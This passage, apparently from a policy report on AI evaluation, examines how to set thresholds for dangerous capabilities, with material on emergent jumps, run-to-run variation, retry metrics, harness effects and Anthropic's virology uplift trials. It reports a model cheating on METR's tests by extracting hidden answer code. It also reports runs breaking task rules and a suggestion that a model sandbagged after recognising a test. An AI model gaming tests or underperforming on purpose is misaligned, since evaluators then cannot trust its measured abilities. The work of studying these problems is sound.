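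Du, Zeng and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*, trained more than 30 models with 300 million to 32 billion parameters. They plotted test scores against pretraining loss, the average error in predicting the next token of the training text. Models with the same loss performed alike whatever their size. On eight of the twelve test sets, scores improved from the start as loss fell. On the other four, which covered school and professional examinations and mathematical word problems, scores stayed at chance until the loss fell to about 2.2, then began to rise.

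The pattern on the examinations also appeared when Du and colleagues used a continuous measure, the probability that a model gave to the correct option. Another continuous measure, the Brier score, for which lower is better, began to improve before the loss reached 2.2. Du and colleagues reply that a better Brier score does not always mean a better grasp of the task, and a small calculation supports them. With four options, a model that gives 25 per cent to the right answer and 75 per cent to one wrong answer has a Brier score of 1.125. If it spreads the 75 per cent evenly over the three wrong answers, the score falls to 0.75, although the right answer is no more likely than before.

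These results count against the claim that abrupt gains come from scoring alone. However, performance climbed gradually once the loss fell below 2.2, so the curve bends at that point but does not jump. A threshold there would lack the main advantage of one set at a jump.

Later studies give evidence both for and against real jumps. Sun and Wang (2025), whose work Berti and colleagues summarise, analysed 1,186 models on six tests and 4,569 on six harder ones, and found continuous, sometimes wavy curves on all twelve. This is limited evidence against jumps, because the pooled curve would still be smooth if every family of models jumped but each did so at a different size. Gu and colleagues (2025) mixed invented biographies into ordinary web text and varied the biographies' share of the mix. Below a critical share, models memorised essentially none of the facts, even after seeing each one thousands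 of times. The transition remained when they measured it by loss.

Evidence from inside a model could settle some individual cases. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes research by Olsson and colleagues on induction heads, components that let a model continue a sequence that appeared earlier in the same text. In the models studied, induction heads formed during a short stretch of training, between about 2.5 and 5 billion tokens, and the ability to learn from context improved sharply in the same window. When the researchers changed the design to make induction heads easier to form, deeper models improved earlier, and one-layer models gained an ability they otherwise never developed. This is stronger evidence of a real transition than any test curve. But Barez and colleagues add that researchers have made nearly all such findings after training, so for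 now the findings are more useful for confirming a jump than for warning of one.

### Chance differences between training runs

Most published curves include one training run at each model size. A run depends partly on its random seed, which fixes chance elements such as the model's starting values and the order of its training data. In *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2026) examined whether the seed affects where a jump appears.

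Researchers trained small models on counting and addition, using 250 random seeds at each model size for counting and 200 for addition. In the addition task, the models trained on numbers of up to 35 digits and were tested on 40-digit numbers. At many sizes, the runs split into one group that did well and another that failed. As a result, with the same data and training settings, the curve of scores against model size had an abrupt jump for some seeds and was nearly straight for others.

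The most common result jumped at a particular model size. Over the same range, the share of runs that reached at least 20 per cent accuracy and the average accuracy of those runs both rose gradually. However, no model with fewer than three layers learned to add the longer numbers, and a cluster of successful runs appeared suddenly at three layers, well before most runs succeeded. Zhao and colleagues take three layers to be the minimum capacity that the task requires.

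To check whether all-or-nothing scoring had produced the clusters, they replaced it with a continuous measure, the model's largest error on any single token of the answer, and found that the clusters remained.

Training hundreds of large language models from scratch would have cost too much, so the researchers started with openly available Qwen2.5 models. They reset the final attention layer and the output layer to random values, then trained the model again on a mixture of news text and multiple-choice examination questions. They did this 80 times for each mixture. With 5 per cent examination questions, most of the half-billion-parameter models scored close to zero. With 10 per cent, one cluster stayed near zero and another scored 25 per cent or more. Above 20 per cent, all 80 scored around or above 25 per cent. The larger model, with 1.5 billion parameters, reached that level consistently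 with the 10 per cent mixture. The two clusters at 10 per cent also appeared in a continuous measure of error, and a statistical test for multiple peaks gave a probability below 0.001 that a single-peaked distribution would look so divided.

Guessing on four-option questions produces a score of 25 per cent. The models in the lower cluster hadn't learned to answer in the required format, while many in the upper cluster had learned the format but little else. So this experiment shows a real split between runs, but mostly in the ability to follow an answer format, which isn't a dangerous skill.

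Another invented example shows how gradually changing odds can produce a jump. Suppose the chance that a training run acquires some ability is 10, 30, 50, 70 and 90 per cent at five increasing model sizes, and a developer trains one model at each size. The developer has a 57 per cent chance of seeing a single clean switch from failure to success, which could come after any of the first four sizes. In another 41 per cent of cases, a larger model will fail where a smaller one succeeded.

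This matters most for thresholds set on model size or training compute. If one company's model gains an ability at a certain size, another company's smaller model may also have it, and a threshold set at the first model's size would miss the smaller one. A threshold set on the test score is less likely to have this problem, because it applies to any model with the ability.

It is unclear how far this applies to the most advanced models, because Zhao and colleagues worked with models thousands of times cheaper to train, and resetting two layers only approximates a fresh run. Barez and colleagues cite a 2025 study by van der Wal and colleagues in which capabilities generally emerged at similar stages across seeds, although some runs differed substantially. This suggests that a single run is usually a fair guide to when an ability appears, but a developer with only one run cannot tell whether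 it is an exception.

### When the whole chain has to succeed

Even if the underlying skill grew smoothly, the risk may have jumped, as with the ten-step weapon described earlier. Suppose attackers make 100 attempts a year at the 32-step task with a model's help, and each complete success does one unit of harm. Expected annual harm is then 100*p*<sup>32</sup>, which rises as steeply as the rate of full success. Giving partial credit would smooth the test curve but wouldn't reduce the harm.

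Shah and colleagues, most of whom work at Google DeepMind, accept that the all-or-nothing result is often what matters about a capability, because it determines whether people can use it. This weakens their own case for smooth progress. They also suspect that some reanalyses showing smooth progress rely on hindsight, since researchers may find a measure that rises evenly only after they have seen the natural measure jump.

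The curve in this example is steep but continuous, so the threshold still has to be set from a limit on acceptable harm. A limit of 10 units a year puts the threshold at a per-step reliability of 0.931, and a limit of 30 puts it at 0.963. Two regulators whose limits differ threefold would therefore set thresholds only about 3 percentage points apart, which is much of the benefit of a true jump. But moving from the lower threshold to the higher one means cutting errors per step from 6.9 to 3.7 per cent, which could take a developer a whole generation of models.

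The argument also depends on how attackers work. If they can easily repeat a failed attempt and need only one success, the model becomes dangerous at a lower reliability than the single-attempt curve suggests. With 20 independent tries, the chance of at least one success is about 10 per cent at a per-step reliability of 0.85, 50 per cent at 0.90 and 99 per cent at 0.95. If a skilled person can take over whenever the model gets stuck, partial progress is dangerous too, and a graded score is the better indicator. Testers therefore need both the success rate and a graded score, and a risk model to work out which one tracks the harm.

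### Locating a jump and stating its uncertainty

Suppose six models, evenly spaced on a capability scale, score 10, 12, 17, 35, 41 and 44 per cent. An analyst can fit several curves to these scores and compare their errors, usually measured as the sum of the squared differences between the actual and fitted scores.

| Curve | Squared error | Where it places the change |
|---|---|---|
| One straight line | 81 | No change |
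| Two lines with separate slopes | 3.0 | Between the scores of 17 and 35 |
| Two parallel lines | 4.0 | Between the scores of 17 and 35 |
| Smooth S-curve | 4.8 | Steepest at a score of 27 |

Two lines fit far better than one. With separate slopes, the scores rise by 3.5 points per model before the gap and 4.5 after it, so the pace hardly changes. The distance between the lines, measured halfway across the gap, is 15 points. That is the estimated size of the jump, and it is smaller than the 18-point difference between the two neighbouring models because ordinary progress accounts for the rest. The 95 per cent confidence interval runs from about 6 to 24 points, even if the analyst treats the location as known. (With dates on the horizontal axis, the same comparison can test for a trend break.)

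Two lines always fit at least as well as one, so the analyst has to estimate how often chance alone would improve the fit this much. The analyst looked for the best place to break the line, and with at least two models on each side there were three candidates. A standard F-test gives a probability of 0.037, below the conventional limit of 0.05, but that figure is valid only if the analyst chose the break before seeing the scores. A change-point test corrects for the search. A simple version multiplies the probability by three, giving 0.11, which is above the limit.

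The result changes again if the analyst assumes that the two lines are parallel. With fewer quantities to estimate, the probability for a known location falls to 0.005. There are now five possible gaps, because a shared slope allows one side to have only a single model, so the corrected figure is about 0.02. Whether the six scores show a significant jump therefore depends on an assumption about slopes that six scores are barely enough to test. The problem is worse with four models, because two lines with separate slopes can pass exactly through any four results. A perfect fit would then not be evidence of a jump.

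Curvature methods address a different question. Instead of assuming a break, they fit a smooth curve and look for the place where it bends most sharply or climbs most steeply. The S-curve in the table has the formula

score = 9.5 + 34.5/(1 + *e*<sup>−2(*x* − 3.55)</sup>)

where *x* is the model's position from 1 to 6. Its upward bend is sharpest at a score of 17, it is steepest at 27, and it levels off most sharply at 37. An analyst who wants a line where rapid improvement starts would choose 17, and one who wants the middle of the rise would choose 27. The change-point method gives no single number, only the range between 17 and 35. All these answers describe the same data. Those from the curvature method also shift if someone stretches the scale, as the squared scores did earlier.

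Road-safety researchers have met the same difficulty. *Latent Class Logit Kernel Framework for Surrogate Safety* (Al-Haideri, Liu and colleagues, 2025) estimates how close to a collision drivers get before they switch to defensive driving. It fits curves to vehicle movements at roundabouts and derives candidate thresholds from each curve's steepest point, its tails, and the crossover where defensive driving becomes more likely than routine driving. For time to collision, a simple indicator that assumes constant speed, the steepest points fell at a stable and believable 0.8 to 1.1 seconds. A more elaborate indicator that also used acceleration and curvature gave unstable results on the full data, including a crossover at 34 seconds, which is too early for any driver to brake. Fitting a curve always produces a number, so analysts should check whether that number is plausible and stays stable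 when the data change.

In the example, testing one more model would be more useful than running another statistical test. A model halfway between the third and fourth should score near 18 or near 33 if the jump is real, and about 26 if scores follow the S-curve. Developers can often create such a model with little extra effort, because they save intermediate versions during training, as Du and colleagues did about every 43 billion tokens. Until someone tests one, the honest way to report this jump is as a rise of roughly 6 to 24 points somewhere between scores of 17 and 35, with a note that a smooth curve fits almost as well.

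### How rare large jumps are

A suspected jump is also more believable if jumps are common. Shah and colleagues argue that general capability, meaning performance across many kinds of task, rarely makes large jumps relative to increases in inputs such as computing power, data and research effort. They don't claim the same about progress over time, because AI systems that automate research could greatly increase the research effort in any given month.

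They argue partly from the history of technology. When thousands of people work on improving something, the work divides into many smaller problems, and a breakthrough on one usually leaves the others as bottlenecks. They cite a search for exceptions by Grace and colleagues, which found several cases where a technology advanced at once by more than a century of progress at its earlier rate. But Grace concluded that such jumps were rare, given how widely the researchers had searched.

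Predictions of language models' performance have varied in accuracy. One study that Shah and colleagues cite predicted average error across 17 tasks to within 1 percentage point, using a twentieth of the compute of the model it was predicting. Another extrapolated broad test scores over a tenfold increase in compute and was wrong by up to 20 points. On individual tasks, most reported jumps do not exceed 50 points. Shah and colleagues found only a few cases of a model going from chance to above 90 per cent, including GPT-3 on a set of mathematical word problems and GPT-4 on a task that researchers had chosen because larger models tended to do worse on it. Both jumps followed an increase in training compute of about tenfold or more, which is unusual between successive models.

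Regulators should be more sceptical of any single positive test result when real jumps are rare. Suppose that 5 per cent of the steps between neighbouring models contain a real jump, and that a statistical test detects 80 per cent of real jumps but also flags 10 per cent of smooth steps. Out of 1,000 steps, it would flag 40 real jumps and 95 smooth steps, so only about 30 per cent of the flagged steps would contain a real jump. These figures are invented, but the proportion will be low whenever real jumps are much rarer than false alarms.

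The argument is less reassuring about dangerous capabilities than about general ones. Shah and colleagues regard sudden improvements as manageable if they are not too large, too frequent or too general, because a model that suddenly improves at one skill will often lack others that a harmful plan needs. But if an attacker lacks only one skill needed to build a working weapon, a narrow jump in that skill is enough. Their 50-point figure also allows a model to go from 20 to 70 per cent in one step, crossing two of three thresholds set at 25, 50 and 75 per cent.

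## Deciding from results that vary between runs

The methods described so far treat each model's score as a known number, but a model may score 48 per cent in one test and 53 per cent in an identical test the next day. If the threshold is 50 per cent, someone has to decide whether the model has crossed it.

### Where the variation comes from

Language models choose each token partly at random, so two attempts at the same task can go quite differently. In *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026) gave three models 500 programming tasks under various settings and ran each test ten times. The highest and lowest of the ten scores differed by 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points, depending on the settings. Setting the temperature (which controls how random the choices are) to zero did not remove the variation, because rounding and the way servers group requests still differ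 between runs.

Scores on a single task vary far more between runs than averages over 500 tasks. In *SaaS-Bench* (2026), a test of AI agents on business software, three runs of one task from the same starting state scored between 0 and 0.679. The variation is concentrated in borderline tasks. When *AgentLens* (2026) tested one coding model five times on each of 32 scenarios, the model passed 15 every time, failed one every time, and had mixed results on the other 16.

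Testers can average out this randomness by repeating the test, but how many repeats they need depends on what they want to know. Seah, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains*, report that in a joint exercise by government AI institutes, which included two hacking tests, uncertainty about the success rate fell over the first five attempts and then levelled off. Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka (2026), in *Identical Runs, Different Results*, compared coding agents on a single task, which required many more runs. With three runs each, the weaker combination of agent and model came out ahead 28 to 44 per cent of the time, and they estimate that telling the agents apart would take roughly 39 to 113 runs of each. The error of an average shrinks with the square root of the number of runs, so halving the error takes four times as many runs.

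The evidence so far suggests that prompt wording is a smaller problem. Seah and colleagues found no significant effect from changing the agent's instructions. An attacker would keep whichever wording worked best, so it makes more sense for testers to search for a good prompt and then use it in every run than to average over several wordings.

Testers also have to fix the harness (the software, tools and settings, including temperature, through which they test the model), the computing budget and the scoring rules. An average over two harnesses doesn't describe the model's performance with either, and repeating a test under one set of conditions doesn't show how the model would perform under others. One of the models that Bjarnason and colleagues tested, for example, solved 31 per cent of the tasks at its recommended temperature and 20 per cent at zero.

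Two studies found different effects from raising the token budget. Seah and colleagues doubled the limit from 2.5 to 5 million tokens for one model on the harder hacking test and saw almost no improvement. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026) allowed between 5 and 100 million tokens per attempt and found large gains on several tests, including cybersecurity. The difference may lie in the models, since McFadyen and colleagues found that newer models usually scored higher at large budgets, where they solved harder tasks. A budget that was large enough for one generation of models can therefore be too small to show everything the next can do. McFadyen and colleagues recommend reporting performance across a range of budgets. A regulator could then use results at the high end to judge what well-resourced attackers might achieve, and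 results at the low end for attackers with little money.

### How often a one-success rule goes wrong

A threshold might require safeguards if a model completes a simulated attack at least once in ten attempts. The lowest cyber threshold that Anterola and colleagues propose has this effect, because it is met when the lower end of the confidence interval for the success rate is above zero. After one success in ten attempts, the lower end of a 95 per cent interval is about 0.25 per cent, so one success is enough.

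If the model's true success rate is *p* and its attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success in *n* attempts is

1 − (1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup>

The table shows how often four possible rules would fire.

| Rule | True rate 1% | True rate 5% | True rate 20% |
|---|---|---|---|
| At least 1 success in 10 | 10% | 40% | 89% |
| At least 2 successes in 10 | 0.4% | 9% | 62% |
| At least 1 success in 30 | 26% | 79% | 99.9% |
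| At least 2 successes in 30 | 4% | 45% | 99% |

Whether each of these outcomes is an error depends on the success rate the regulator is worried about. If any ability above zero is too much, a model with a true rate of 1 per cent has crossed the threshold, and the first rule misses it 90 per cent of the time. If the regulator would accept a rate of 1 per cent but not 20, the same rule gives a false alarm for 10 per cent of models with a 1 per cent rate and misses 11 per cent of those with a 20 per cent rate.

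Requiring two successes in ten runs almost eliminates the false alarms, but it misses 38 per cent of the models with a true rate of 20 per cent. Requiring one success in 30 misses almost none of those models but produces more false alarms. Requiring two successes in 30 produces fewer errors of both kinds than requiring one in ten, but it takes three times as many runs.

No rule gives consistent results for a model right at the threshold. Irregular's *Deriving Capability Levels From Evaluation Results* suggests measuring a model's capability by the difficulty at which its success rate crosses a preset level, such as 10 per cent. A model with a true rate of exactly 10 per cent has a 65 per cent chance of succeeding at least once in ten attempts. More attempts narrow the range of true rates for which the result is in doubt, but they don't eliminate it.

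The number of attempts is effectively part of the threshold. A model with a true success rate of 1 per cent has a 63 per cent chance of at least one success in 100 attempts and a 95 per cent chance in 300, so a developer who wanted to stay below a "non-zero" threshold could run fewer attempts. Anterola and colleagues therefore want the number of attempts, the token budget and the harness fixed in advance.

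The rule should also forbid discarding results. Suppose a developer sees a success in the first ten attempts, calls it a fluke, and counts only a second set of ten. For a model with a true success rate of 5 per cent, the chance of triggering safeguards falls from 40 to 16 per cent, because both sets now have to contain a success. A developer who wants more evidence can run more attempts, but the first ten should still count.

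A few failures are weak evidence that a model lacks a capability. After ten failures in a row, the true success rate could still be as high as 26 per cent, at the 95 per cent confidence level. Ruling out a rate of 5 per cent takes 59 straight failures, and ruling out 1 per cent takes 299.

Even that applies only to the conditions tested. In *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do*, Barnett and Thiergart (2024) argue that a success proves a model has an ability, but no number of failures proves it lacks one, because better tools might have brought the ability out. They cite a test in which OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo had to exploit a common kind of memory flaw. It first succeeded 5 per cent of the time, but with a new harness it reached 71 per cent in one attempt and 100 per cent in several. They say that testers assessing misuse have to be better than attackers at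 drawing out what a model can do.

### Average success and success in any of *k* attempts

As the 32-step example showed, retries can make an unreliable model dangerous. Bjarnason and colleagues recommend reporting two other measures beside average success: the chance that at least one of *k* attempts succeeds, known as pass@*k*, and the chance that all *k* succeed. If a model succeeded in *c* of *m* recorded attempts at a task, the estimate of the first is

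pass@*k* = 1 − C(*m* − *c*, *k*)/C(*m*, *k*)

where C(*a*, *b*) is the number of ways to choose *b* items from *a*. For a model with two successes in ten attempts, there are 252 ways to choose five of the attempts, and 56 of them contain no success. Its pass@5 is therefore 78 per cent, although its average is only 20.

One model that Bjarnason and colleagues tested solved 34.4 per cent of tasks on average, 52.9 per cent in at least one of five attempts, and 15.5 per cent in all five. If its chance of success had been 34.4 per cent on every task, five attempts would have raised its score to 88 per cent. It gained much less because there were many tasks it almost never solved. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes a similar pattern for GPT-5 on tasks that take a human expert 90 minutes to three hours. The model always succeeded on about a third, always failed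 on another third, and varied on the rest. Retrying helps mainly with tasks on which results vary, so testers have to calculate pass@*k* task by task rather than from the average score.

Pass@*k* suits an attacker who can retry easily and recognise success, such as someone looking for an exploitable flaw in a copy of a program on their own computer. It suits someone breaking into live networks less well, because a failed attempt may alert the defenders. The average success rate matters more for that attacker, because it measures the chance of succeeding on the first attempt. The average is also right for estimating harm from a criminal who attacks thousands of companies and profits from each success, since the expected number of successes is the average rate multiplied by the number of targets.

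The value of *k* has to come from the risk model, because a large enough *k* turns almost any non-zero success rate into near-certainty. The risk model should also specify what feedback an attacker would get after each attempt. McFadyen and colleagues let models submit answers repeatedly, and in some runs told them whether each answer was correct. The feedback helped most on tests where it could guide further search. A hacker knows at once whether a stolen password works, but someone with five versions of a laboratory protocol may have no way to tell which is correct without trying them all, so pass@5 would overstate how much the model had helped.

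Scoring mistakes also matter more when any single success counts. In one of their studies, Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka found that ten of 312 runs had broken the task's rules on using data, including the seven with the highest scores. Excluding the ten lowered the best score from 0.829 to 0.770, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, but barely changed the differences between the averages. Under a one-success rule, one such run could trigger the threshold, so someone should inspect every success before it counts, which is practical when successes are rare.

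### A time horizon that depends on how testers score cheating

Evaluators can find cheating by inspecting runs and still not know how to score it. METR (2026) faced this problem in June when it tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. METR measures a model's time horizon, which is the time a human expert would need for tasks that the model completes half the time. It counts a run as cheating if the model exploits a bug in the test environment or uses a method that the task forbids. GPT-5.6 Sol cheated more often than any public model METR had tested with the same harness. In one task, it extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer.

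| Treatment of cheating runs | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failures (METR's standard method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as successes | Over 270 hours | Not given |

The model would fall below a 50-hour threshold under the standard method and above it under either of the other two. METR normally runs each task six times. Sixty runs would probably narrow the confidence intervals, but they wouldn't determine which method to use.

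Each way of handling runs in which the model cheats has a drawback. Counting them all as failures probably understates the model's ability, because it might have solved the task honestly if it had kept trying. Counting them as successes credits the model with work it didn't do. Discarding them left METR with no data on several of its most informative long tasks.

The best choice depends on the danger being tested. Copying a hidden answer is not evidence that a model can do research, but when the threshold is for hacking, breaking into the scoring system may be the ability testers want to find. A regulator should therefore decide separately for each threshold how to treat such runs, before seeing any results.

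METR did not consider any of its three estimates robust. It instead relied on other test scores supplied by OpenAI and on the long-term trend in AI capabilities to conclude that the model did not meet OpenAI's Critical level for AI self-improvement.

### One model on two harnesses

The harness can matter just as much. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* (September 2026) reports the model's results on unfamiliar puzzle games that humans can solve completely. ARC Prize, which runs the test, used two harnesses. The Standard harness is the same for every company's models and carries forward only the notes the model selects. The Provider Adapter harness also preserves the model's hidden reasoning between moves and summarises long conversations so that the model can keep using earlier work.

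Astra's best score was 62.7 per cent on the Standard harness and 99.9 per cent on the Provider Adapter. Those two runs used different reasoning-effort settings, but with both at the maximum, Astra still scored 62.7 per cent on the Standard harness and 98.6 per cent on the Provider Adapter. With reasoning effort set to "none", Astra still scored 96.7 per cent on the Provider Adapter.

OpenAI had reported a similar effect in July in *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026). Preserving reasoning and summarising long conversations raised GPT-5.6 Sol's score from 13.3 to 38.3 per cent on the public version of the games. OpenAI benefits from higher scores, but ARC Prize's own results for Astra make the finding more credible.

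These games do not measure a dangerous ability, but if they did, a threshold at 80 per cent would be meaningless until someone specified the harness. ARC Prize now reports both scores because the Standard harness allows a fair comparison between companies, while the Provider Adapter shows what a model can do with the features its developer built for it. A threshold for misuse needs a test closer to the Provider Adapter, since attackers have no reason to use a weak harness. But if each developer chooses its own harness, a company can keep its score down by choosing a poor one. A regulator could require testing on both a common harness and the strongest one available, and apply the threshold to the higher score.

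### How instability affects fixed lines and jumps

Random variation mainly affects decisions about models that score close to a fixed threshold. Suppose the threshold is 50 and a single test has a standard deviation of 3 points, meaning that about two-thirds of results fall within 3 points of the true score. A model with a true score of 48 has a 25 per cent chance of scoring above the threshold on a single test. Averaging four tests reduces that chance to 9 per cent, and averaging sixteen reduces it to 0.4 per cent. A model with a true score of 40 is very unlikely to cross the threshold even on a single test.

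When a regulator places the line at a jump, variation can also affect where the line goes. Suppose three successive models have true scores of 20, 30 and 34, and the regulator puts the line in the middle of the largest gap. The line should be at 25. With one test per model and the same standard deviation, there is a 21 per cent chance that the second gap will look larger than the first. The regulator would then put the line between the second and third models, and the second would have no safeguards. Any later model with a similar score would probably have none either, whereas a misreading at a fixed line affects only the model tested.

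Averaging four tests of each model reduces the chance of choosing the wrong gap to 5 per cent. A bigger jump reduces it even more. If the true scores are 20, 50 and 54, the chance is only about 0.02 per cent with a single test of each model. The line goes near 35, about 15 points from the models on either side, so testers are very unlikely to misclassify either. Variation between runs is therefore a good reason to distrust lines at small jumps, but it strengthens the case for lines at large ones.

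A change of harness is more dangerous when measuring jumps, because it can create an apparent jump, as a revised test can. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* reports that people widely compared Astra's 99.9 per cent with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8 per cent, a difference of 92 points. Sol's score came from the Standard harness, on which Astra scored 62.7 per cent. On that harness, the difference is 55 points, which is still very large, but more than a third of the apparent jump came from the change of harness.

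A fixed line has a different problem, because it becomes stricter when the harness improves, even if nobody intended that. If a better harness adds 10 points to every model's score, a line at 50 catches models that would previously have scored 40. In both cases the remedy is to rerun the older models and reset the line if necessary.

### Margins around a line

In the earlier example of a jump at 62, a cautious developer would start safeguards somewhat below the line. A regulator can calculate how large that margin should be. If the line is at 50 and the average of four tests has a standard error of 1.5 points, safeguards have to begin at a measured score of about 47.5, a margin of 2.5 points, to have a 95 per cent chance of catching a model with a true score of 50. But a model with a true score of 46 then has a 15 per cent chance of getting safeguards it doesn't need. With sixteen tests,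 the margin shrinks to 1.2 points.

Why 95 per cent? The choice depends on how bad each kind of error would be. Manufacturers use similar margins, called guard bands, when they decide whether to approve a process. *A Hybrid Statistical Learning Framework for Capability-Based Decision Support in Manufacturing* (2026) treats guard bands as approximations to a rule based on costs. The rule is to approve only if

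probability of failure ≤ *c*<sub>FR</sub>/(*c*<sub>FA</sub> + *c*<sub>FR</sub>)

Here *c*<sub>FA</sub> is the cost of approving something that should have failed, and *c*<sub>FR</sub> is the cost of rejecting something that was fine.

For AI, *c*<sub>FA</sub> would be the cost of clearing a dangerous model and *c*<sub>FR</sub> the cost of restricting a harmless one. If the first is 19 times the second, the regulator should clear a model only when the probability that it is dangerous is at most 5 per cent. Suppose a model is equally likely to have a success rate of 1 per cent, which is acceptable, or 20 per cent, which is not. After ten failures in ten attempts, there is still an 11 per cent chance that the true rate is 20 per cent, so the regulator should not clear the model yet. That chance would fall below 5 per cent only after 14 straight failures.

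People will disagree about how to weigh false alarms against missed dangers. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) makes this point about audit thresholds, noting that some people would rather accept unnecessary audits and others would rather accept that some dangerous systems escape close scrutiny. If a regulator publishes the relative weight it gives these errors, both groups can at least see how it chose the margin.

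This kind of margin covers only random error. The 2.5-point margin in the example would not have covered the 36-point difference between Astra's scores on the two harnesses. If testers suspect that attackers could build a better harness, they need a separate and probably much larger allowance, and they can't estimate its size by repeating runs on their own harness.

### Separate levels for entering and leaving a category

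Developers retest models after updates, and a model near the threshold may move in and out of the category by chance. If the threshold is 50, a model with a true score of 50 has an even chance of scoring above or below it on each test. Its developer would have to keep adding and removing safeguards even though the model's ability had not changed.

Thermostats avoid the same problem by switching the heating on at one temperature and off at a slightly higher one. A regulator could likewise put a model into the category at a measured score of 50 and take it out only if its measured score falls below 45. With a standard error of 1.5 points, a model with a true score of 50 would then leave the category by chance in about one retest in 2,300. If its true score fell to 42, perhaps because the developer had removed dangerous knowledge from it, it would leave 98 per cent of the time.

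Separate levels for entering and leaving a category suit one-success rules especially well, because a success is much stronger evidence than a failure. A model with a true success rate of 5 per cent that succeeds once in ten attempts has a 60 per cent chance of failing all of the next ten. If ten straight failures were enough to leave the category, the model would probably leave at the first retest. A regulator could instead require 59 straight failures, enough to rule out a rate of 5 per cent, on a harness at least as strong as the one that produced the success.

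The main objection is that two models with the same score can be treated differently. A model that scores 47 after an earlier 51 stays in the category, while one that has only ever scored 47 stays out. This is defensible when the developer has made only minor changes, because the earlier result is still evidence about the current model. It is harder to defend for a substantially new model, and a developer could try to escape an earlier result by giving an updated model a new name. The regulator therefore has to define how much a model must change before its earlier results no longer count.

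## Setting a line when newer models score lower

Repeating a test shows how much one model's score varies by chance. A regulator faces a different problem when a new model scores lower than the one it replaced, as happened in Anthropic's trials of how much its models help people plan how to make a virus. The regulator has to decide whether the newer model is really less dangerous.

### Anthropic's virology trials

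Anthropic described the trials in its system card for Claude Opus 4.5, the report it published with the model. PhD-level experts had to write a step-by-step protocol for reconstructing a difficult virus. Some could use the model, while a control group had only the internet. The consulting firm Deloitte designed the task and a marking scheme with 18 possible critical failures, any one of which would probably make a protocol unusable. Uplift was the assisted group's average score divided by the control group's.

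The twofold uplift that Opus 4.5 narrowly missed, at 1.97, was one of two warning signals that Anthropic had registered in advance. The other was an average of fewer than 4.5 critical failures in the assisted group. Claude Sonnet 3.7 had given an uplift of 1.32 and Opus 4 one of 1.82. Anterola and colleagues report a later judgement that Opus 4.6 was slightly less helpful than Opus 4.5. The system card that Anthropic published for Opus 4.6 gives these averages for the assisted groups:

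| Model | Days allowed | Score | Critical failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4 | 2 | 0.50 | 8.4 |
| Opus 4.5 | 4 | 0.61 | 5.6 |
| Opus 4.6 | 3 | 0.52 | 6.6 |

The earlier card had given Opus 4.5 a score of 0.668 and 5.8 failures. The revision matters because the earlier rise was so small. A score of 0.668 and an uplift of 1.97 imply that the control group averaged 0.339. If that average still stands, the revised score gives an uplift of 1.80, slightly below the figure for Opus 4. (Anthropic may have revised the control group's score too, which would change the result.)

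The fall did not last. *Section 2*, an online summary of the April 2026 system card for Claude Mythos Preview, reports an average of 4.3 critical failures for the model, which would have met the original signal of fewer than 4.5. But Anthropic had tightened the signal to fewer than 1.8 two months earlier, in the Opus 4.6 card, so Mythos Preview fell well short. Anthropic had warned in the Opus 4.5 card that the signal was very conservative and might change, and it considered the new figure a better match for the obstacles people face in a real laboratory. Even so, it moved the line one model before the old line would have been crossed, which makes it harder for outsiders to trust the result.

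### What could explain the fall

Chance may explain why a newer model scores lower. In its account of the virology trials, Anthropic does not state how many experts took part. The groups in a separate Anthropic trial on acquiring biological weapons had 8 to 10 people, according to Future of Life Institute's *Human uplift trials* (2025). If the virology groups had nine people each and individual scores had a standard deviation of 0.15 (an invented figure), the 95 per cent confidence interval for an uplift of 1.97 would run from about 1.4 to 2.7.

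Groups of nine would be large enough to show that the model helped, since the assisted group scored about twice as high as the control group, but far too small to distinguish 1.82 from 1.97. On the same assumptions, a 95 per cent chance of detecting that difference would require about 1,300 people in each of the four groups. *Evaluating Human-AI Safety* (Vaccaro, Song and colleagues, 2026) criticises developers' uplift studies for inadequate samples. It recommends a 95 per cent chance of detecting the smallest uplift that would be a safety concern, which is much easier than ranking two similar models.

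They also want researchers who find no significant difference to run an equivalence test, which checks whether the true difference lies within limits fixed beforehand. In another Anthropic trial, on creative biology with 20 molecular biologists, the groups that used Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6 did not differ significantly. A trial this small is weak evidence that the two models are equally helpful.

The time allowed also changed, and the scores in the table rise with the number of days. Anthropic acknowledged that this might explain some of the differences. Dividing by the control group's score corrects for extra time only if it raises both groups' scores by the same proportion. Suppose the control group scores 0.30 and the assisted group 0.60, an uplift of 2. If an extra day adds 0.10 to both scores, the uplift falls to 1.75, although the assisted group is still 0.30 ahead.

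Refusals are an unlikely cause, because Anthropic used "helpful-only" versions of the models, without the training to refuse harmful requests. These versions came from an earlier stage of training than the released models and might have lacked some later improvements, but Anthropic compared the two on automated tests and judged the relevant abilities comparable.

Anterola and colleagues suggest that Opus 4.6 may have recognised the trial as a test and underperformed. Removing refusal training might not prevent this. Testers could check the model's reasoning for remarks about being tested, or present the task to some participants as ordinary laboratory work and see whether the model helps them more.

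Weaker elicitation can lower a score without any change in the model. In *Calculation and Rejection Diverge in Language Models Tested at Known Mechanical Limits*, Yang and Wang (2026) gave language models engineering problems in which a steel beam carried more load than it could bear, or a turbine disk spun faster than its bursting speed. In one experiment, Claude Opus 5 rejected only 19 of 40 impossible designs when asked for a full set of answers. When asked only whether the load or speed was achievable, it rejected all 40 and raised no false alarms. A tester who asked a new model for the full set of answers and an old one only about achievability could easily mistake the new model's lower score for a loss of ability.

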